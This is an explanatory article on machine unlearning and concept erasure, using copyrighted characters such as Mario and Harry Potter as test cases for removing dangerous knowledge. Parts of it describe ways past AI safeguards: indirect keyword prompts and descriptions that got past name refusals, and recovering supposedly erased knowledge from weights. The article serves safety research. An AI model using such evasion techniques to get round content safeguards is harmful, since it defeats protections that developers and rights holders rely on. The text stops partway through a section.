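# Copyrighted characters as a test case for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models

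## Why researchers erase cartoon characters to learn about dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen material. For image generators, researchers usually call this concept erasure. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the field to the European "right to be forgotten", a privacy right that lets people demand that companies delete their data. People now also want to remove copyrighted works, toxic text and dangerous capabilities from models.

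Nintendo might ask a developer to stop its image generator from drawing Mario, while a biosecurity agency might ask the same developer to remove from its chatbot whatever would help somebody make a biological weapon. Staff can start testing the Mario change in an afternoon by typing in prompts and counting the pictures that show him. They can also invite strangers to try to bring him back, and publish every prompt that works, because the worst result is an unlicensed picture of Mario. Little of this is possible for the weapons request, because it takes a specialist to judge whether an answer would really help, and publishing the prompts that defeated the safeguard would itself be dangerous.

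That is why unlearning research often uses famous fiction, such as Mario. Who's Harry Potter describes an early attempt to make a language model forget J. K. Rowling's novels. But success or failure with such material may not be evidence about the weapons request at all.

Methods that erase a character may also work on dangerous knowledge. Liu notes that when the target is a concept or a piece of knowledge, most methods are roughly the same fine-tuning procedures that researchers use on specific examples, except that they must also find examples to train on. But results from characters may not carry over fully, because a character falls somewhere between a specific record and a broad capability. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning works best on specific, identifiable data, such as one person's records, and much less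 well on broad capabilities, which a model can rebuild by recombining harmless things it still knows.

### How the two kinds of model work

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Training compares the network's outputs with examples, computes a loss that measures the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The finished network has no "Mario" file that someone could delete the way an administrator deletes a row from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a piece of information in a model's weights.

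Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole continuation $z$ after an opening $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it will produce that exact phrase about 36% of the time, the product of the three probabilities. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026), a study of songs and books, counts a passage as extractable once this product reaches 0.001, or roughly one success in a thousand tries. Forgetting in a language model is therefore a matter of degree. Fine-tuning can make a sentence about Hogwarts very unlikely, but someone still has to choose the probability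 below which it counts as forgotten.

Most of the image generators in this field are diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design on which Stable Diffusion rests. During training, an encoder first compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, $z$. The training program then adds random noise $\epsilon$, in an amount that depends on a step number $t$, and the network tries to guess what noise went in, with the caption $y$ as a clue. The loss is the squared error of that guess:

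$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict that noise, subtracts some of the predicted noise and repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. A decoder then turns the cleaned-up grid into pixels.

The symbol $\tau$ stands for the text encoder, a separate network that turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token. Those vectors reach the picture through cross-attention layers:

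$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each location in the unfinished picture has a query, a row of $Q$, and each token of the prompt has a key in $K$ and a value in $V$. The product $QK^T$ scores how well every location matches every token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a sensible range. The softmax turns each location's scores into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the average of the values under those weights. This process can produce a character that the prompt doesn't name. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently yield Mario. They call such a prompt an indirect anchor.

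One more piece of machinery matters for erasure. Left alone, a diffusion model tends to follow prompts loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, fixed this by blanking out the caption at random during training, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt $c$ and with an empty one, $\varnothing$. At each step of drawing, the program asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

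$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

With $s = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $s = 1$ the model uses its ordinary prompted prediction. Larger values push the prediction further in the prompt's direction but make the images less varied. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with $w = s - 1$.) Suppose that, for one number in the grid, the empty prompt gives 0.2 and "Mario" gives 0.3. At $s = 7.5$ the program uses 0.95. Most of that value comes from the bracketed difference, so a developer can stop Mario from appearing by changing what the word "Mario" contributes to the difference, while leaving the network's ability to draw him mostly intact.

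### Suppression and removal

Suppression and removal can look identical from outside. A model whose knowledge has been suppressed doesn't show the content in ordinary use but could still produce it. Removal means the information is no longer in the weights, so no input or small change to the weights brings it back. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for image generators in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* Their "guidance-based avoidance" steers image generation away from a concept that the network may still be able to draw, while "destruction-based removal" makes the network itself unlikely to produce the concept, however it is steered.

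Whether a developer needs suppression or true forgetting depends on what access an attacker has. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), suppression holds under standard conditions against someone who can only send prompts. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can probe and retrain them, so only true forgetting is enough in that case.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, built a network small enough to show the difference between hiding and deleting number by number. It takes in 16 values, each recording how strongly some feature is present, compresses them into four, and then estimates the original 16 from those four. The features therefore have to share the four values. In the clearest case, features A and B lie in opposite directions along one axis, so deleting B's direction also deletes A's. The researchers froze the input side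 of the network and trained the output side to stop reconstructing B.

After training, B's output fell almost to zero, and as a detector of B it scored 0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then restored only B's bias, a constant that the network adds to B's value before changing any negative result to zero. The detector's score rose to 0.815. Inputs that contained B had still been raising its value, but training had lowered the bias enough to make the result negative. The recovery was partial, since the repaired detector caught only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B when false alarms were held to about 1%.

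As a control in the same experiment, the researchers tried a different repair, taking the absolute value of the hidden score. This raised B's output, with the largest increase for inputs that contained A and no B. Anyone who claims to have recovered erased content therefore has to show that the output tracks that content, not just that it increased. When Samanta and colleagues let the input side of the network change at the same rate as the output side, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), although flexible predictors could still find traces of B inside. The two networks retained quite different amounts of B, even though both had stopped outputting it.

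Language models show the same pattern, though they are far more complex than a network with a four-number bottleneck. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers trained a model to unlearn facts about authors, then asked it for an author's full name. When they also supplied the opening words of the answer, the model completed it with the supposedly forgotten name about 90% of the time. The training had mostly suppressed the form of the sentence and left the name in the model.

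To test how often unlearning suppresses knowledge without deleting it, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran twelve unlearning methods on an image classifier to make it forget one class, such as birds. Many of the methods reduced its accuracy on birds to zero. The researchers then adjusted a handful of internal features toward their values in the original model, and for most methods the classifier recognised birds again, in several cases every time. This is weaker evidence of suppression than it appears, because the test feeds in information from the original model, amplified tenfold. A high score shows that the later layers can still use that information to identify birds, but not that the earlier layers still compute it. One method that resets whole layers scored zero throughout, which is consistent with this interpretation.

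*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) divides the training data into two non-overlapping parts: the forget set, whose influence should be removed, and the retain set, whose influence should stay. The retrained reference model starts again from the initial weights and trains on the retain set alone. Because it never trains on the forget set, researchers have long treated it as the standard that an unlearned model should match.

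In practice, the forget set is whatever the developer collects to represent the target, and the retain set is often a modest sample of what the model should keep. *CURaTE* (2026) explains that many methods include a loss on the retain set to preserve existing knowledge during the update. Without this or a similar constraint, the update can easily remove Mario by destroying the model's general ability to draw.

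### What "clear ground truth" can mean

Characters appeal to researchers as test material because they seem to come with clear ground truth. Ground truth here means three things: a known boundary around the material to be removed, an output that a judge can recognise, and a reference model that was never trained on that material. Characters only partly provide the first two, and a reference model is rarely available.

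Mario has a name, an owner and a set of official designs, so he is more clearly defined than most concepts. Even so, the boundary quickly becomes unclear in the training data. Liu argues that even plain retraining is hard, partly because it requires finding every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens. Bogen and colleagues ask what a developer should delete to erase Spiderman. Removing the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Removing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also damage much of the model's other knowledge.

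Even a text with fixed wording can appear in many places in a training corpus. Jha and colleagues searched one corpus for "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found that five-word sequences matching the corpus covered 94.2% of the lyrics, with matches in at least 147 documents. Among the sources they examined, the lyrics appeared in a Python file and a restaurant review. Some of the matching text can be older than the song itself. A recent song by The Weeknd matches text in the corpus because it quotes a poem from 1910. A character has no single text to search for, so its traces are presumably harder to list than a song's.

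Hazardous knowledge is even harder to separate from other knowledge. A few items have clear boundaries, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, which Bogen and colleagues mention, but most do not. They observe that a high-school chemistry course contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, yet nobody proposes deleting high-school chemistry. Such knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, so a developer who draws the boundary broadly takes knowledge away from doctors and students.

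Characters are a good test case mainly because they are easy to recognise. He et al. ask whether a picture is so similar to a character that a viewer would recognise it. They had GPT-4V, a model that can read images, answer yes or no automatically, with 82.5% accuracy. That is accurate enough to compare methods whose results differ widely, but less reliable when the results are only a few points apart. Some pictures are also borderline, such as a moustached plumber in green. A court would ask whether the picture is "substantially similar" to the original, and Bogen et al. stress that no formula decides this.

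A single picture of Mario proves that a model can still draw him, but failed prompts can't prove that he is gone, because an untried one might still work. The same is true of anything researchers try to remove, but with weapons it can also be hard to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has most of a recipe and asks for one missing detail about a chemical reaction. The reply would look innocuous to nearly any judge, and its danger would depend on what the user already knew. Benchmarks of hazardous knowledge avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, which have right answers but don't directly measure whether a model can help someone cause harm.

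Reference models are scarce for everybody because retraining a large model for each deletion costs too much, and outsiders usually lack the original training data. *FIT to Forget* (2026) gets around this by inventing material that no model has been trained on, fine-tuning one copy of a model on all of it and another on only the part to keep, and using the second copy as the reference. This method requires invented material, so it wouldn't work for Mario, who was already in the original training data.

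The nearest thing to a reference model for cartoon characters is CommonCanvas, a family of image generators trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, which permit sharing. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), its makers describe training on roughly 70 million such images, with results comparable to Stable Diffusion 2. When Bogen and colleagues asked it for Mickey Mouse, it produced something very like him, and Alkhatib and colleagues got it to produce SpongeBob.

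Alkhatib and colleagues take the result as a sign that models generalise to things absent from their training data, and conclude that a retrained model is the wrong standard. Bogen and colleagues also expect models to generalise, but they attribute the result for Mickey to photographs that people take at Disney World and upload under free licences. Freely licensed pictures seem the likelier explanation for SpongeBob too, since a licence filter checks who gave permission, not what is in the picture. Filtering by content is also hard. For *Opt-In Art* (2024), researchers filtered a collection of photographs to try to build a training set with no art in it. The filters cut the number of images containing artwork from 315 in every 10,000 to 72. At that rate, a set of ten million pictures would still include about 72,000 containing art, making it a poor basis for claiming that a model was trained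 without any.

Even if somebody did train a perfectly clean model, it would still be unclear what that model ought to do. Liu asks how a language model should identify Joe Biden if it has never learned that he is a politician. Similarly, an image generator trained without Mario must draw something for "videogame, plumber", and many drawings would be equally reasonable. An unlearned model could therefore differ from the clean one without being wrong.

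Alkhatib and colleagues would drop the reference altogether. They propose that a developer choose a test for acceptable outputs, then guarantee that at least $1-\alpha$ of outputs pass on material the model should keep and at least $\beta$ fail on material it should forget. This is attractive for Mario because the test exists and customers can understand the numbers. The guarantee assumes that the prompts people send resemble those in the test, and they concede that this assumption can fail when someone deliberately probes for the forgotten material. It fits a customer who types "videogame, plumber" by accident fairly well, but someone seeking information about a pathogen would look for prompts the developer had not tried.

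## How the presence of a character is measured

The guarantee that Alkhatib and colleagues propose depends on a test that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. For Mario, this means deciding whether he appears in a picture. Luxi He and colleagues built such a test for a study known as CopyCat, after its code. They wanted to find out how easily people can get image generators to draw copyrighted characters, including by accident, and how well the usual safeguards prevent it.

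The researchers chose 50 characters from 18 studios and subsidiaries, including Mario, Pikachu, Batman, Elsa and SpongeBob. They favoured popular franchises because models are more likely to have trained on pictures of them, so the results may not hold for obscure characters. They tested four image generators whose weights anyone can download (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α and DeepFloyd IF) and one available only through OpenAI's service, DALL·E 3. They also tested a video generator, VideoFusion. Most of the detailed results are for Playground v2.5, which produced the best images.

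### DETECT and CONS

The first score, DETECT, counts how many of the characters appear:

$$\mathrm{DETECT}(f,p,m) = \sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} d\left(C, f_{p,m}(C)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the list of characters, and $f_{p,m}(C)$ is the picture that generator $f$ produces for character $C$ from prompt $p$ with safeguard $m$. The detector $d$ returns 1 if the picture shows the character and 0 if it doesn't. With 50 characters, the score runs from 0 to 50.

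A developer could bring DETECT down to zero by returning a grey square for every prompt. The second score, CONS, is there to catch this. For each character, GPT-4 listed a few general traits $s(C)$, which the researchers checked by hand. Mickey Mouse's trait, for example, is "cartoon mouse". Another model then looks at the picture and estimates the probability $c$ that the answer to "Does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" is yes. CONS is the average over all the characters:

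$$\mathrm{CONS}(f,p,m) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} c\left(s(C), f_{p,m}(C)\right)$$

To find out which values count as high, the researchers gave Playground v2.5 the correct names and got a CONS of 0.74. When they replaced three letters of each name at random, the model mostly drew something unrelated and CONS fell to 0.33.

Suppose Mario's trait is "video game plumber" and a user types "Mario" with no safeguard in place. If the image shows Mario, it adds 1 to DETECT, and if the second model gives an 80% probability that the image shows a video game plumber, it adds 0.8/50, or 0.016, to CONS. A safeguard that produces some other plumber would remove the 1 and keep the 0.016, while one that produces a landscape would remove both.

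CONS is a lenient measure of what the user wanted, since a person who typed "Mario" presumably wanted Mario. He et al. assume that people may be satisfied with a picture that keeps the general traits. The two scores also conflict for Mario, because the traits that earn a high CONS, "videogame, plumber", are an indirect anchor that makes the model draw him.

### Prompts with and without the name

Playground v2.5 drew about 60% of the 50 characters when prompted with only their names. With one random letter changed in each name, it drew only 8, and with three letters changed it drew 1. Adding an unrelated word such as "dancing" made little difference.

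Even if a developer blocks a list of names, a model can still generate many of the characters. The researchers had GPT-4 describe each character in about 60 words without naming it, and these descriptions produced about 48% of the characters. DALL·E 3 refuses prompts that contain the names, but some descriptions got past its safeguards too.

The researchers generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how closely the text encoder's vector for each description aligned in direction with its vector for the character's name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 characters, and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16.

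The researchers then looked for the shortest prompts that would work. GPT-4 suggested 50 keywords for each character, and the researchers tried several ways of ranking them. The most effective was to count how many captions in LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images, contained both the keyword and the character's name. The same count on three collections of ordinary text worked less well, probably because developers of image generators are more likely to train on LAION. The top five keywords in the LAION ranking worked almost as well as a 60-word description, and the top twenty worked better.

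A test that uses only names would therefore miss many of the ways to get a model to produce a character. Researchers can use the ranking method to find some of these systematically, but it can only rank words that somebody has already suggested.

### Prompt rewriting and negative prompts

Companies that run image generators often rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. He and colleagues imitated this with instructions that other people had extracted from OpenAI's system. The instructions told GPT-4 to describe a specific different character in detail. For "Mario", it described a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. That description fits Mario, so it isn't surprising that rewriting often failed to keep the character out of the image. Across all the characters, failed rewrites contained more of the character's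 top five LAION keywords (0.67 on average) than successful ones (0.39).

The researchers also tried negative prompts, which list what the picture should avoid. In the guidance formula, the negative prompt $n$ takes the place of the empty one:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, n)\right]$$

For example, one number in the grid might be 0.2 for the empty prompt, 0.3 for "Mario" and 0.28 for the rewritten prompt. The researchers set $s$ to 3. With an empty negative prompt, the program uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.08 = 0.44, which overshoots the value for Mario. With "Mario" as the negative prompt, it uses 0.3 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.24, which moves the picture away from him.

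The researchers ran each combination three times on Playground v2.5. The average scores were:

| Negative prompt | DETECT, name as prompt | CONS, name as prompt | DETECT, rewritten prompt | CONS, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten keywords | 23.3 | 0.72 | 7.0 | 0.81 |
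| Character's name | 23.7 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Character's name and ten keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting the prompts alone cut the number of characters from about 30 to 14, and adding the character's name and ten keywords as a negative prompt cut it to about 4. CONS rose slightly, probably because the rewritten prompts contain more detail. Telling the model to avoid a "copyrighted character" did not help.

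When the prompt was the character's name, using the same name as a negative prompt had only a modest effect. He and colleagues take the persistence of characters under negative prompts as a sign that the models are deeply anchored to the names. The formula offers a simpler explanation for this case. If both prompts are "Mario", the bracket is zero, so the negative prompt cancels the exaggeration but the program still uses 0.3, the model's ordinary prediction for Mario.

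The combined safeguards also worked on the other models the researchers could control. DETECT fell from 33 to 1.7 on Stable Diffusion XL, from 33.7 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF and from 24.7 to 4.7 on PixArt-α. It fell less on VideoFusion, from 28.3 to 11.3.

A developer has to know which character a prompt will produce to put the right name in the negative prompt, and the main experiments assume that the developer knows. In a separate test, a language model distinguished 200 descriptions of characters from 200 ordinary prompts with 95% accuracy. It missed about 6% of the descriptions and flagged about 3% of the ordinary prompts. A real service would receive a much higher proportion of ordinary prompts, so most of its flags could be false alarms, though a false alarm only adds an unnecessary negative prompt.

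Prompt rewriting and negative prompts suppress characters without any training, so the model's weights don't change. Playground v2.5 can still draw Mario as well as before, and anyone who downloads it can leave both out. A DETECT score of 4 therefore describes a service with these safeguards switched on.

### How reliable the judge is

DETECT uses GPT-4V to decide whether each picture contains a copyrighted character. To check its accuracy, six of the researchers labelled 200 pictures and took the majority view as correct. GPT-4V agreed with the majority on 165 pictures (82.5%), compared with about 100 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65. Most pairs of researchers had a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8, so some of the disagreement comes from pictures that people also find hard to classify.

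GPT-4V's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was most accurate when asked whether the image showed any copyrighted character and, if so, which one. When the question named the character, accuracy fell to 69%. The two other models tested as judges also did worse with the name. Perhaps the name makes a judge more likely to report the character in anything that vaguely resembles it. On 50 further characters, GPT-4V was right 80% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.52.

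An overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether GPT-4V misses characters that are present or reports ones that are absent. The difference matters for erasure because every missed character makes a safeguard look better than it is. Stable Diffusion XL scored 1.7 with both safeguards, so GPT-4V can't have reported an absent character in more than one or two of every fifty of those pictures. But the low score doesn't limit how many characters it could have missed.

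Chance is another source of error, because each run produces one picture per character. If a prompt produces Mario one time in ten, three runs will all miss him 73% of the time. If it produces him one time in a hundred, it takes about 300 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing him at least once. DETECT is reasonable for comparing safeguards because it averages over 50 characters, but it is poor evidence that one particular character is gone.

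Lookalikes cause a different problem, because the detector's output is only yes or no. If a model draws Luigi, a moustached plumber in a green cap, instead of Mario, it scores zero for Mario, but its developer has the same legal problem because Nintendo owns both characters. A plumber with the moustache and overalls but no cap has some of Mario's traits, and sensible people could disagree about whether he counts as Mario. DETECT still records him as 0 or 1, so it can't distinguish a method that changes the hat from one that changes the whole figure.

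### Recognition and copyright infringement

GPT-4V may recognise a character in a picture that a court would not call substantially similar to a protected work. He et al. give the example of Mickey Mouse, whose original version, from *Steamboat Willie*, wears no white gloves and is in the public domain in the United States, whereas the familiar gloved version is still under copyright. GPT-4V would presumably recognise both. A model can also make the opposite mistake, because it won't recognise a close copy of an obscure character it has never seen.

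Courts have only begun to apply these rules to image generators. A Chinese court has held one service liable for pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In the United States, Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney on 11 June 2025. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) describes the case as the first by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company. One of the studios' examples is the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". According to the Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future* (2025), the studios place Midjourney's pictures next to their own characters in the complaint and allege substantial similarity.

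Warner Bros. filed a separate suit on 4 September 2025, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*. Most earlier copyright suits against AI developers concerned the use of protected works for training. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that the studios focus on outputs, although they also object to the training. Their main evidence is therefore a prompt and the resulting picture, much like the evidence in a CopyCat experiment.

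Graphic Policy's *Court Suggests Disney v. Midjourney Go to Mediation* (2025) reports that the court combined the two suits in November 2025 and told the parties to try mediation by 19 August 2026. The litigation continued after that date, and on 29 September a magistrate judge approved an agreement about Midjourney's training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) summarises the agreement. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos that it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copies include the captions. Unlike other researchers, who won't have that access, the studios' experts could therefore count how often "Chewbacca" appears beside his picture in the data that Midjourney used, whereas He and colleagues had to count in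 public collections.

Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case. In July 2026, it asked the judge to reject the claim of contributory infringement, which would make it liable for what its users do (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). It relied on a March Supreme Court decision that limits this kind of liability for internet providers. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). In October, PayAuthors listed the motion as undecided.

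Even a finding of substantial similarity might not settle the case, because Midjourney is relying on fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Daily Journal's *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in August, the judge suggested the studios' own use of copyrighted works in AI development could be relevant to that defence. As of October 2026, the parties were still exchanging evidence, so researchers who use characters as a test case have no ruling from this dispute to compare with GPT-4V's answers.

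### Characters in models that read images

CopyCat tests only whether a model draws a character. Many chatbots can also answer questions about pictures, and a company that wants its character removed may care about that too. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (Kwon, Yun and Kim, 2026) introduced a benchmark for these models called CoVUBench.

The researchers began by inventing 20 characters and logos. For each one, Google's Gemini model wrote a "persona blueprint", a structured list of facts such as a character's personality, main ability and home world. An image generator then drew each character in many settings, including as an action figure and as a print on a T-shirt. The researchers discarded anything that matched a registered trademark or an existing picture online. The result was 2,420 question-and-answer pairs. Some questions name the character ("What is the primary ability of VLUBC000?"),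 and others show a picture and ask about the character in it.

Because the characters are invented, a model must be trained on them before unlearning can be tested. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights, until the models reproduced almost all the correct keywords. They then marked 5% of the training data as the forget set and tried five unlearning methods.

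Three of the benchmark's six scores measure forgetting, and the other three measure what the model retains. Efficacy is the percentage of correct keywords that no longer appear in answers about the forget set. Generality is the same percentage for new pictures and new wordings of the same characters. Divergence is meant to measure how far the answers' meaning has moved from that of the correct ones. Fluency and Specificity measure answers about characters that the model should keep, and Capability is accuracy on general tests of image understanding.

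On the larger model, gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, reached an Efficacy of 82 but brought Fluency down to 51. A method that trains the model to prefer refusals kept Fluency at 72, but its Efficacy was only 11. On the smaller model, no method had an Efficacy above 48. With the forget set enlarged to 20% of the data, gradient ascent and two of the other methods erased everything in it, but Fluency and Specificity fell to zero, so these models had also lost the characters they were supposed to keep.

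Kwon and colleagues conclude that the methods with low Efficacy and high Divergence have learned a superficial habit of refusing, but this doesn't fit the numbers well. A refusal wouldn't contain the correct keywords, so a model that refused would have a high Efficacy. With an Efficacy of 11, the model still gives about 89% of the keywords, yet its Divergence of 93 should mean that its answers are far from the correct ones. The figures would make sense if the published Divergence scores measured similarity instead, so Efficacy and Generality are safer to rely on.

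Gradient ascent and a related method reduced a model's ability to answer questions about a character much more when the question named the character than when it showed a picture. A model could therefore fail to answer a question that names VLUBC000 and still recognise the character on a T-shirt. He and colleagues found a similar result with indirect anchors, where removing one way of asking for a character left others that still worked.

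### Harry Potter and a reference model

Unlike those two benchmarks, *MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, 2024) compares its results with a retrained reference model. It is a benchmark for language models, and one of its two test collections is the Harry Potter novels. Under its six criteria, an unlearned model should no longer repeat the text word for word, answer questions about its contents or reveal that the text was in its training data. The model should also keep its other abilities, and unlearning should still work when there is more material to forget or when several deletion requests are made in a row.

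In MUSE, the forget set consists of the Harry Potter novels and the retain set consists of pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki, as *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes. The model is supposed to lose the books and keep what fans have written about them, so it may still identify Hermione if the wiki pages do. MUSE therefore doesn't test whether a model has forgotten Harry Potter. The two sets contain different documents, but many facts appear in both.

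Researchers found a language model, ICLM-7B, that had not trained on the novels, so it can serve as a reference model. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses it this way. In the earlier experiment in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), researchers had no access to the original training data and relied partly on a graded score for how familiar with the books a model seemed from its answers.

The reference matters most for the privacy score. An attack called Min-K% Prob looks at the least likely tokens in a passage, because a model usually finds fewer surprises in text that it has trained on. The attack's success at telling the forget set from similar unseen text is its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. MUSE compares the AUC for the unlearned model with the AUC for the retrained one:

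$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If the AUC is 0.7 for the unlearned model and 0.5 for the retrained one, the score is 0.4. The ideal score is zero. A score far from zero can mean that the model still assigns the novels too high a probability, or that unlearning has made them so improbable that they stand out, which lets an attacker infer that somebody tried to remove them.

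*MUSE* tested eight unlearning methods on models with about 7 billion weights. Most of the methods reduced word-for-word copying and knowledge of the contents to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. A test that looks only at outputs, as DETECT does, would not have revealed the leakage. However, *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob, which is used to measure leakage, can give quite different results depending on which passages researchers use.

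*TOFU* (2024) uses invented authors, which makes the boundary between what to remove and what to keep clearer and means the reference model takes less compute to train. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes 200 of these authors, each with 20 questions and answers, and a reference model trained only on the authors to be kept. But a model learns about these authors only in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas Mario may appear in thousands of its training captions, so a method that removes an invented author may not work on him.

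## How an image generator is made to stop drawing a character

Anyone who downloads a model can leave out prompt rewriting and negative prompts, so a developer who wants to publish a generator that won't draw Mario has to change its weights. Most current methods for doing this build on ones from 2023 and 2024 for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Two of those earlier methods, ESD and UCE, are still standard points of comparison, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026).

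### ESD: fine-tuning away from the name

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). The developer has to supply only the name of the concept to erase, because everything else the training requires comes from the model itself.

Training uses two copies of the network. One stays frozen with its original weights $\theta^*$, and the other has weights $\theta$ that training can change. At each step, the trainable copy starts turning noise into a picture of "Mario" and stops partway, leaving an unfinished picture $z_t$. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt "Mario" ($c$) and once with an empty prompt. The program combines the two predictions into a target:

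$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

It then adjusts $\theta$ to bring the trainable copy's own prediction for "Mario" closer to that target. The researchers ran 1,000 of these steps.

This is the guidance formula with a minus sign, and $\eta$, usually 1, sets the strength of the push. In the earlier example, one number in the grid was 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.3 for "Mario", so the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If training reaches that target and leaves the empty prompt at 0.2, guidance at $s = 7.5$ gives 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.1 = −0.55, where the original model gave 0.95. Ordinary guidance therefore now pushes the picture away from Mario.

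Gandikota and colleagues derived the target from a statement about probabilities. They wanted the new model to produce each picture $x$ with probability

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

where $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the picture deserves the label "Mario". With $\eta = 1$, a picture that is 1% likely to deserve the label gains ninetyfold on one that is 90% likely to.

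ESD's two main variants train different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help draw things like cars whether or not the prompt mentions them. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x mostly affected prompts that included his name, while ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for artists' names and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Mario falls between these cases, because people can ask for him by name or through an indirect anchor.

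### UCE: solving for new attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training. Each cross-attention layer contains two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn a token's vector into its key and its value. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) showed how to calculate replacements for these matrices directly.

The developer makes a list $E$ of concepts to erase and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve. Each erased concept $c_i$ gets a replacement $c_i^*$, such as "art" for an artist's name. The new matrix should treat the erased concept as the old one treated the replacement, so its target output is $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_i^*$. It should also leave the preserved concepts alone. Both wishes go into one sum of squared errors:

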